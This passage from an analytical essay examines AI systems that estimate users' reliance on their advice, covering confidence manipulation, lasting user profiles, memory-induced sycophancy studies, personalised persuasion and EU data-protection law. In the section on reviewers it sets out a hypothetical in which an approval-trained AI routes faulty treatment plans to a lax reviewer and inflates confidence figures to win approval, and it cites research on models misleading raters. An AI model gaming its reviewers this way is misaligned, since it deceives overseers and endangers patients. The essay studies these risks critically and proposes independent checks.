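The last row is a scenario that assumes perfect control over self-confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude from it that shaping self-confidence could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative change in how often people accept advice, from 27.9% to 41.2%, and doesn't measure accuracy. If the AI were right in half of the disagreements, and people were equally often high and low in confidence, accuracy in those disagreements would rise from about 51% to 60%. The scenario also assumes that confidence causes the difference in acceptance, although people may feel less sure about the cases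 where they know less.

More importantly, the system would have to detect when the AI was wrong. If it could do that, it could withhold the wrong advice without changing users' opinions of themselves.

The proposed method makes the ethical problem worse. The researchers found that people were more confident after reading positively or negatively worded summaries than neutral ones with the same facts, so they suggest changing the tone of the text. The correlation between the strength of the tone and self-confidence was weak, at 0.22. Tone might also affect whether people expect the share price to rise. A model that predicted whether a person's confidence would be high or low was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the system would often push people's confidence in the wrong direction.

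The encyclopedia's standard examples of manipulation include making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes raising doubts about a user's perception among its signs of manipulation. Lowering Boyd's self-confidence to make Boyd accept more advice would fit that description, even if the advice were good.

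Takayanagi and colleagues distinguish their proposal from calibrating self-confidence, which means matching a person's confidence to their actual performance. The same distinction separates a defensible method from a manipulative one. In their example, experts predict the market correctly 65% of the time after an extreme event and the AI 55% of the time, but the shock leaves the experts unsure of themselves. A system could rewrite the news in a more reassuring tone, or it could show the experts both success rates, which would give them a reason to trust themselves that they can check.

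### When the person reviews the system's own work

The incentive to manipulate is strongest when a person approves work the AI has done and the AI's training rewards approval. The AI then benefits directly from the reviewer's over-reliance, and a model of the reviewer shows where that over-reliance is greatest.

Williams and colleagues explain why targeted manipulation has been less of a problem with the paid annotators who rate a model's answers during training. The model normally has no information about who will rate an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general and can't single out the most trusting ones. Such tricks can still do damage. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

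A reliance estimate would let an AI system target the users least likely to catch its faults. Suppose a system drafts treatment plans, and Ames and Cole each review half of them. Ames approves 90% of faulty plans and Cole approves 10%. If the system produces 100 faulty plans and divides them evenly, 50 get through. If it learns to produce faulty plans only when Ames is reviewing, 90 of the 100 get through, and Cole, who would have caught most of them, sees none. The hospital then sees 10 rejected plans instead of 50, so the system appears to have improved.

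A system could also use the confidence display to win approval. If it could set its own figures, it might show high confidence to reviewers who check less when they see it, and give the others detailed reasons instead. Approval rates would rise in both groups even if the plans were no better.

Tailoring could also improve oversight. A program could detect that Ames approves nearly everything and prompt Ames to examine certain plans more closely. The program would need to be independent of the system under review, which should have no access to reviewers' identities or reliance estimates. The hospital could also base the system's reward on specialists' checks of a random sample of approved plans rather than on the approvals.

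But hiding the reviewer's name may not be enough. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who converse with a model reveal information about themselves that the model can use to target them. If Ames sends plans back with comments, a system could learn to recognise Ames from the comments alone.

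## Keeping a reliance estimate in a lasting user profile

The methods described so far can all run within a single session. If the aid deletes its reliance estimate when Dr Ames logs off, it has to start again the next morning, but a wrong estimate can do harm for only a day. A *user profile* keeps the estimate, including any errors, for months.

The simplest profile would record how often Ames accepted right and wrong advice on each kind of case. It could also include what the system infers from those counts, such as the label "overrelier" or the factor *b* that describes how Ames reads percentages. It would also need a history of the figures, warnings and explanations that Ames saw, because accepting advice marked 72% differs from accepting advice marked 94%.

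### What a longer record adds

In an earlier example, after 100 cases, Ames's rate of accepting wrong advice could still be anywhere from 24% to 76%. If Ames handles 100 such cases a month, about 114 wrong recommendations will conflict with Ames's first diagnosis over a year. If Ames accepts half of them, the range will narrow to between 41% and 59%.

A lasting profile helps most with rare errors. If the aid misclassifies an uncommon cancer as a harmless mole about once a month, a single session will almost never show how Ames responds, while a year provides about a dozen cases. A lasting profile also lets the system use diagnoses confirmed later, such as by a biopsy after three months, which it could not do if it deleted its records the same evening.

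Storing the estimate also reduces the number of planted errors. Two probe questions on each of 200 working days would give Ames 400 pieces of false advice a year. If the hospital stored the estimate and refreshed it every three months with two probe questions, Ames would receive eight.

All of this assumes that the habit lasts. If 30% of people switch habits each period, as in an earlier example, a 94% probability that someone is an overrelier falls to 57% after two periods and 53% after three, barely better than chance. If only 5% switched each period, the probability would still be 82% after three. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for reliance on AI. The nearest evidence is the two-week retest by Karvelis and colleagues, which used a human adviser and found poor consistency.

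### When the label outlives the habit

A stored correction for over-reliance can cause under-reliance if the user's habits change. Suppose Ames learns over the winter to take percentages at face value, but the aid still uses the old profile and shows 72% when the true probability is 80%. If an operation is worth its risks only when the diagnosis is at least 75% likely, Ames will always reject the aid's recommendation to operate, although the diagnosis is right in 80 of every 100 such cases.

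A system that counted only accepted errors would treat this as a success, since Ames also rejects the 20 wrong recommendations. To detect the problem, it would have to count the correct recommendations Ames rejects and record the figure shown each time.

Keeping memories up to date is hard for general assistants too. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which "long-term accuracy" rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. That is a large improvement, but ChatGPT still fell short on about a quarter of the test.

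A label can also prevent the system from collecting the evidence that would remove it. Suppose the aid hides doubtful answers from overreliers, and its error detector catches 16 of every 20 wrong answers. Ames then sees about two informative errors per 100 cases instead of nine or ten, so the system needs roughly five times as many cases to find out whether Ames has changed. A detector that catches more errors would lengthen the wait further. In the alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the tailored policy hid every wrong medicine from overreliers, which left only second-best recommendations as evidence.

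The remedy is to show Ames some of the advice that the rule would normally hide, much as Modiste retries forms of help it has rarely used. But each trial exposes Ames to the risk that the rule was supposed to remove.

Using a label for another task can do harm even when the label is accurate and recent. Suppose the hospital connects a chest X-ray tool to the same profile, and Ames judges advice on X-rays as well as Dr Cole judges advice on lesions. If the tool hid the answers flagged by the imperfect error detector from the earlier example, Ames would make five fewer correct diagnoses per 100 X-rays, as Cole did with lesions. A safer profile would keep a separate estimate for each task and treat an estimate from another task as a weak first guess at most.

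### What general assistants remember

Unlike a clinical aid, which covers one kind of work, a general assistant carries information across nearly everything a person does with it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's help page for Gemini all describe personalization that persists across conversations.

| Assistant | What it can draw on | What the user can check or switch off |
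|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps | An editable summary, a list of sources under some answers, unpersonalized temporary chats |
| Claude | Topics saved from chats and from tasks the user delegates | Each saved topic, which the user can edit or delete; a pause and a full reset; incognito chats |
| Gemini | Past chats, instructions, connected Google apps | An off switch for each chat, and an option to regenerate an answer without personalization |

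Claude's memory is on by default for personal plans and off by default for organisations on its current system. Google also turned on Gemini's use of past chats by default.

Personal agents, which carry out tasks for users, may collect more data about them. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse builds continuously updated profiles. According to internal instructions that TIME reviewed, Muse maps users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymized insights across its system. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across projects and everyday tasks. An agent that makes suggestions all day has many more chances than a chatbot to observe which ones a person accepts without checking.

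None of the three companies' help pages on memory describes estimating how readily a user accepts wrong answers, or using such an estimate to adjust how sure the assistant sounds. The assistants could still do this, especially as OpenAI warns that its list of sources may not show every factor behind a response. But there is no documented case of these assistants doing the tailoring proposed for Ames and Dr Boyd.

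Expressed confidence could still change in a simpler way, through saved communication preferences. Claude can save these, so someone who once asked for answers without hedging might get less cautious wording months later, whether or not they tend to over-rely on the assistant.

### How stored context changes the advice

Experiments on memory have mostly measured whether an assistant agrees with the user, not how confident it sounds. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people, who asked an average of 90 questions each. They then gave five language models accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum and measured how often the answers found no fault with the person asking.

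Adding a memory profile based on a participant's chats raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Some of the increase may have little to do with knowing the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, after synthetic conversations that weren't based on any participant's chats.

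In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software condenses past chats into short notes. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. They mainly measured how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer after answering correctly without any context.

With the full conversation available, GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7% of moral dilemmas. With notes from commercial memory systems, the rate rose to 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0, although Mem0 supplied only 1.3 notes on average. The increase was much smaller on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

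Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that condensed the conversation, which kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's objections to it. With Mem0, the rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%, when the assistant had originally pushed back instead of supporting the mistake. It fell to 6.9% when the user had also admitted the error. A reliance profile could lose context in the same way. It might record that Ames accepted wrong advice but omit that Ames was covering an unfamiliar clinic or corrected the mistake an hour later.

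Irrelevant memories can also affect an answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of facts about a user and then a question. For the median model, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted answers in 53% of the cases designed to test this. In another set of cases, the median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs or traits 97% of the time. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause such failures, so these rates describe hard cases, not everyday use. Still, they show that a model told about a user's habit in one area may also use that information in others.

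This also makes reliance harder to measure. Disagreements are the main evidence of a person's reliance habit, and an assistant that adjusts its answers to match remembered opinions produces fewer of them. Boyd might appear to accept more advice only because the assistant had begun to repeat Boyd's views.

### Personal details and persuasion

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) tested whether personal details make an AI's advice more persuasive. In the experiment, 240 people with investing experience ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. Several rankings were defensible, so moving towards the AI's ranking was not necessarily a mistake.

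The researchers varied two kinds of personalization independently. *Style-based* personalization matched the AI's manner of writing to the participant's personality. *Context-based* personalization connected the AI's arguments to details such as the participant's job, income, household and values. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

| Outcome | Without style matching | With style matching | Without personal context | With personal context |
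|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

The effects of personal context were statistically significant in all three rows, but the effects of style matching were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

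People who received context-based arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and intelligence were not detectably higher. A company that monitored only user ratings would have missed the effect. Personal context changed how people ranked the stocks but not how likely they said they were to invest in them. The measure of whether those intentions shifted towards the AI's first choice averaged 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 without it.

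Participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it, though they judged its advice less correct. The larger shift is partly arithmetic, because people who already agreed with the AI had no room to move closer. Rahman and colleagues still call information about a person's earlier position "a persuasion asset", since it shows who has the most room to move.

Participants knowingly filled in the questionnaire and used the AI only once, so the experiment didn't test a profile built up over months. It also didn't use a reliance estimate. Less experienced investors felt more influenced, but personalization did not reliably affect them more than it affected experienced ones. It is unknown whether adding a reliance estimate to personal facts would make an argument even more persuasive.

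### Who else would want the record

A file of reliance estimates on thousands of people can be sold, subpoenaed or stolen, whereas an estimate deleted at the end of a session is of little use to anyone else. Estimates also become more accurate as records accumulate, which helps those who would misuse them. If a year of records let the dishonest vendor from the earlier example classify 95% of users correctly instead of 70%, its success rate would rise from 62% to 77%.

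A seller would benefit most from knowing which people accept a recommendation without comparing alternatives. A fraudster would want to know who follows false instructions about money, and data from a general assistant is more likely to reveal this than data from a skin-lesion aid. The profile might even include the wording that persuaded each person.

Employers have more legitimate reasons to look at the estimate, since a hospital is responsible for clinicians who approve faulty advice. But the "overrelier" label is a poor measure of diligence. In the study by Swaroop and colleagues, overreliers reported putting in less effort, which a manager could easily interpret as laziness. The label is also relative, so the same method would label half of any hospital's staff as overreliers.

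If the record affected promotion, Ames could escape the label by rejecting advice indiscriminately, as Boyd does. In the earlier table of 100 disagreements, that would reduce Ames's correct diagnoses from 74 to 26.

### Rights over a profile in EU law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers information about an identifiable person, including a profile attached to Ames's login. Article 4 defines *profiling* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as by predicting their work performance or behaviour. A reliance estimate fits this definition. The conditions below come from the text adopted in 2016, which the European Commission proposed to amend in November 2025.

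Article 5 requires data controllers to collect data for specified purposes, keep it accurate and store it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. If a hospital kept estimates to adjust a display and later wanted to use them to choose whom to dismiss, it would need to show that the new purpose was compatible with the old one or find another legal ground, such as consent.

Under Article 15, Ames can ask for a copy of the data and for its purposes, recipients and planned storage period. The data probably includes the inferred label as well as the recorded choices. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate. The court added that the right to correct data doesn't let candidates replace their wrong answers. By the same logic, Ames could challenge a label based on another clinician's cases,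 but could not have an accepted AI error recorded as a rejected one.

Article 21 gives Ames a limited right to object. It applies when the legal basis for the profile is a public task or the controller's legitimate interests, and Ames must give reasons related to Ames's own situation. The hospital must then stop the profiling unless it shows compelling grounds that override Ames's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If the purpose is direct marketing, Ames needs no reason and the hospital must stop. If the legal basis is consent, Ames can withdraw consent instead.

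Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It probably doesn't cover choosing what Ames sees, as long as Ames still makes the diagnosis, but it could cover an automated score that largely determined whether Ames kept a job. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

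The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and these bans have applied since February 2025. For the main one, in Article 5(1)(a), all of the following must hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
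- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

Secretly showing Boyd 94% instead of 80% might count as a deceptive technique. But the ban also requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't apply if the change leads to better diagnoses. It would be much more likely to apply if a vendor used Ames's profile to promote an unsuitable cancer treatment. The ban therefore doesn't settle most of the questions about honesty that altering a figure raises.

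Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list a tendency to believe computers. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive mentions credulity, but it protects consumers, not clinicians at work.

### Controls over the estimate

The most basic control is to let Ames see and check the estimate. The label "overrelier" is too vague to check. A more useful entry would record that Ames accepted 12 of 20 wrong recommendations on skin lesions between January and March, link to the cases, and show how the estimate changes the display. Existing assistants don't always show this much. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, while Anthropic says that users can read everything Claude remembers about them.

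An inference is harder to correct than a fact. If Ames changes the label to "careful", the edit doesn't show whether the system was wrong or Ames has misjudged the habit. The hospital could let Ames challenge the estimate by working through old cases that have confirmed diagnoses, with the aid's real confidence figures on the screen. In the meantime, Ames should be able to return to the standard display. Google offers something similar for single answers, which users can regenerate without personalization to see what it changed.

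A correction may fail even after the assistant records it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studies cases in which an assistant gives more weight to its inferences from past interactions than to the user's current, permissible instruction. The retraction result from Bensal and colleagues is more encouraging because an explicit admission of error removed most of the effect of a stored mistake. Designers would have to test whether changing the profile changes the display.

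Resetting has a similar weakness. If the system deletes Ames's label but keeps the acceptance counts, it can calculate the same label again the next day. A real reset would also have to stop the system from using the old counts. Likewise, deleting a ChatGPT chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so users who want to remove the information have to delete both.

Expiring old records protects people who never open the settings. A hard limit would delete cases after, say, six months. A gradual limit could halve each case's weight every three months, so that a year of records would count as about 43 recent wrong recommendations instead of 114. That makes the estimate less precise but quicker to reflect a change in Ames's reliance. A suitable rate depends on how long reliance habits last, and designers would have to choose one without good evidence of that.

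Storing the profile on Ames's own device would prevent the vendor from building a central list of credulous clinicians, as long as the software doesn't send the estimate elsewhere. The software could still use the estimate to manipulate Ames. Local storage would also work better on a personal phone than on shared hospital computers, and the device would still need confirmed diagnoses from the hospital's records.

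The hospital needs a log of what each person saw to investigate a bad decision or find out whether a correction is out of date. For each case, the log should include the model confidence, the displayed confidence, any advice the system hid and the version of the estimate it used. The hospital should also record changes to the estimate. Anthropic's administrator logs, for comparison, do not record individual members' edits to their memories.

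But a detailed log can reveal the profile it is used to check. If one line shows that the aid changed 80% to 72% for Ames, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the system set Ames's *b* at about 1.5. The hospital would therefore have to protect the log as carefully as the profile, for example by letting safety auditors read it but not Ames's managers. It would also have to delete or anonymize old entries once it no longer needs them to investigate a case.
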